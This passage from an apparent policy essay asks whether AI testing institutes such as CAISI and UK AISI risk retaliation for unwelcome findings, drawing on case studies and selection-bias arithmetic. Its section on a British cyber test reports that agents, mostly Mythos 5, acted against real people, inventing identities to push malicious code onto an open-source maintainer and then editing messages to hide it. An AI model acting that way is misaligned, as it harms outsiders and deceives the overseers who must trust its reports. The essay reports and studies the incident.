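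3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 roughly level with two-month-old American models, but the centre put it level with one that was eight months old. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to accuse the testers of picking ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

The same report had bad news for American companies: V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September the centre had found DeepSeek more expensive. No official is on record as objecting. The timing looks suspicious, since the reported order to stop publishing came less than six weeks after the report. But officials' stated fear was that criminals would misuse advanced models, and a price comparison doesn't help anyone do that.

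The order also didn't stop reports on Chinese models for long. In July the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights (the numbers needed to run it) anyone can download. This was a harder test of the ranking, because GLM-5.2 was awkward for the administration. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, had just described it as about as good as Anthropic's restricted Mythos at finding software flaws, and export controls were supposed to prevent that kind of result.

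CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a milder conclusion. It found that the model's overall abilities resembled those of an American model released six months earlier, and that its cyberattack abilities resembled those of one released four months earlier. UK AISI, which had no reason to please Lutnick, independently found GLM-5.2 level with the same American model on its own narrower cyber tasks, which makes it less likely that CAISI shaded its result to suit him.

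The centre reported that the gap was narrowing, and nobody visibly punished it. This counts slightly against the "moderate" rating for a foreign model that matches domestic ones, although none of these models quite matched them. In NIST's list of the centre's publications, the entries since June 2025 about named models all concern Chinese ones. The list is incomplete, since it omits Kimi K2 Thinking, but it suggests that the centre has mainly been publishing the kind of result least likely to provoke retaliation. The letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) asking the White House to let the centre publish praises this work and cites both DeepSeek reports.

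The centre's reported silence on Chinese propaganda and censorship doesn't fit this pattern. If the reports are right, a finding can disappear even if its score is very low, perhaps for diplomatic reasons or because no one influential cared about keeping it.

### Face recognition in 2019

NIST tested commercial AI long before it had a centre for doing so. In December 2019 its researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, which examined whether face recognition works equally well for everyone. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records.

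The most important error they measured was the false match, in which the software decides that photographs of two different people show the same person. A false match could lead police to arrest an innocent person. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, many of them made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in China didn't have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the photographs used to train an algorithm matter. The most accurate algorithms showed small or no detectable differences between groups.

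This was awkward for the first Trump administration, which was expanding face recognition at airports, and for companies that sold the software to police. Democrats in Congress called for the government to reconsider. Customs and Border Protection replied that its supplier, NEC, had made one of the algorithms that did well. An industry-friendly think tank also emphasised the best performers. Amazon, which sold face recognition to police, had not submitted its software. NIST continued testing, and there is no public sign that anyone tried to cut its funding or remove its researchers over the result.

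The report scores about 2 on the six features, with one point for the companies that lost and one for the airport programme. The form of the test probably protected NIST. It ranked dozens of companies against each other, so a bad score for one helped its competitors, and the winners had a reason to want the tests to continue. A border official who liked the technology could also buy a better algorithm without disputing the finding. A report that a single company's newest model is too dangerous to sell gives that company's customers no such easy alternative.

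### The British test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been running a hacking challenge in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations a total of 19 times.

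Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. It misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 percent). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

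The institute admitted it was partly at fault. It had given the agents internet access on purpose, turned off the companies' filters against cyberattacks and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, though the agent sometimes broke the rules even when it had everything it needed.

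In October the institute published a second investigation into why the model had done this (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advised testers to treat such behaviour as evidence of a real fault even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

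Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day and did not attack the testers. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people. Anthropic and the testers did disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the question was whether better training had improved the models or they had realised they were being tested.

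The British government was supportive too, though cautious with the press. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that in August the institute declined interviews and the government did not make its staff available. On 24 October, the day after the second investigation came out, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, about twice its annual budget, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

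When funding rises a day after a finding, the timing is no better evidence of cause than it would be for a cut. The Treasury must have settled the figure before it saw the headlines about the October report, although it could have been reacting to the incident itself. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to a summer of security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had also been proud of the institute for some time. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the institute's evaluation of an earlier Mythos model had made other countries keen to work with it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

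The features predict this outcome. The companies that looked bad were American, no minister had vouched for Mythos 5, and the finding supported the government's case for having an institute. The case is still informative because UK AISI's own test had let an AI agent loose on the public, which gave anyone who wanted to punish the institute a good excuse. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the obvious criticism when she told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." A hostile minister could have used the institute's admissions to close the programme, but none did.

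These tests cover only the lower half of the ranking. No AI testing body has yet publicly told its own government that a leading domestic model is unfit for release, or that a system the army relies on doesn't work.

### How far the choice of cases exaggerates the risk

The older cases are well known because someone retaliated, or seemed to. Hardly anyone writes about an unwelcome report that a minister read and shelved. A reader who relies on the notorious cases will therefore overestimate the risk of retaliation.

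As an invented example, suppose that government bodies produce 1,000 unwelcome findings, 100 of which score highly on the six features. Retaliation follows 10 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900. Journalists and historians record every retaliation but only one in ten of the findings that drew none.

| | High-scoring | Low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 100 | 900 |
| Followed by retaliation | 10 | 9 |
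| True risk | 10% | 1% |
| Quiet cases that anyone records | 9 of 90 | 89 of 891 |
| Apparent risk | 10 ÷ 19 ≈ 53% | 9 ÷ 98 ≈ 9% |

In the records, the risk of retaliation appears about five times as high as it really is for high-scoring findings and about nine times as high for low-scoring ones. If nobody recorded the findings that drew no retaliation, the risk would appear to be 100% for both.

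The comparison between the two groups holds up better. In the full set, the odds of retaliation are 11 times higher for high-scoring findings:

(10 ÷ 90) ÷ (9 ÷ 891) = 11

In the recorded cases they are still about 11 times higher:

(10 ÷ 9) ÷ (9 ÷ 89) ≈ 11

The 1993 study of guns in the home relied on the same property. A ranking of AI findings can therefore be roughly right even if every probability attached to it is far too high.

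The odds can also be wrong, because they hold only if quiet cases are equally likely to be recorded in both groups. A fierce quarrel that ends peacefully is more newsworthy than a dull report that nobody minded. If historians recorded half of the quiet high-scoring cases, the apparent risk for that group would fall to 18 percent, and high scores would seem to matter less than they do. The six features also came from cases of retaliation, so it isn't surprising that those cases score high on them.

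The rate of retaliation can rarely be calculated because the total number of findings is seldom known, but it can be for the jobs report. A president fired the commissioner over one of the 482 reports since 1985, or 0.2 percent. The ten or so large downward revisions that Michael Strain counted are a fairer comparison, and they give a rate nearer 10 percent for really unwelcome news. With only one dismissal, either rate could easily be several times too high or too low.

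For AI there is even less to go on. In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI had tested over 30 models since 2023, an answer available in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). No known retaliation followed any of those tests. If each test had carried a 5 percent risk, the chance of getting through 30 of them unharmed would have been:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 percent

So a clean record over 30 tests can't rule out a 5 percent risk, and few of those tests can have produced a high-scoring finding. Small risks also add up, so a body that reported five high-scoring findings, each with a 10 percent risk of retaliation, would have a 41 percent chance of suffering it at least once.

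### What is different about AI testing

Testers depend on AI companies for early access to models, so a company wouldn't need to lobby for a budget cut, as the spine surgeons did, to retaliate. UK AISI gets early access to the main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that disliked a report could be slow to answer emails about the next model. Its reputation would suffer somewhat if the testers complained publicly, but testers who hoped to get access back might well keep quiet.

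*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a way to reduce this dependence. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that no company could pick a friendly one. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure. But industry would pay through an opt-in fee, so companies could presumably opt out. The clearinghouse would also be a new federal body overseen by politicians.

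AI findings are unusually easy to bury through secrecy. To hide a bad jobs report, a president would have to cancel a release that banks are waiting for. But a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons contains details that are dangerous to publish, so an official who wants it hidden for political reasons can give a security reason that is at least partly true. Keeping the test secret requires no budget cuts or firings, and the testers themselves may agree to it.

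The budgets are also tiny. Cutting CAISSI's budget would save too little for anyone to justify it as a way to save money, which gives it some protection. But a director could stop a line of work without layoffs, because two or three resignations could be enough.

Delay also does more harm with AI findings than it did with gun research. Guns changed little between 1996 and 2019, so researchers who lost those 23 years could still return to the same questions. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones, and by July it estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber abilities. UK AISI points out that defenders need to use the time before a dangerous ability appears in a model that anyone can download without safeguards. If the gap is four months, officials who hold back a warning for six months use up all of that time. They could do this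 without cutting a budget or closing an agency, and the report would describe an obsolete model by the time a congressional committee got an answer to its letter.

### Whether public alarm and company support will protect the testers

AI testing bodies are arguably safer from retaliation than the precedents suggest. The public is worried about AI, and a politician who silenced the testers shortly before a disaster would face hard questions. In Britain, alarm about AI has brought the AI Security Institute (AISI) money and status. When AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026, his office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Britain is the strongest evidence for this view because the support survived an embarrassing mistake by the testers.

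Companies have also been supportive. OpenAI wants a stronger American centre, and Anthropic took part in the investigation of its own model's misconduct. The two have also promised a new British laboratory for AI and biological threats up to £200 million in free use of their models. These are good signs, but free use is another form of support that a company can withdraw.

Alarm doesn't always help the testers. Fear of models like Mythos was the reported reason for halting CAISSI's public reports. A frightened government may want more testing but less publication, which would protect the testers' budget but leave companies and hospitals without information they need about the threats they face.

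Companies' support for testing may also depend on some of them doing well. The companies that did well in NIST's face recognition tests wanted the next round. Järviniemi and colleagues, however, found the faults of Mythos 5 in models from several companies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to fix such behaviour and still can't. If every leading model fails the same test, the developers will have no good result to advertise and a reason to prefer that the testers work on something else.
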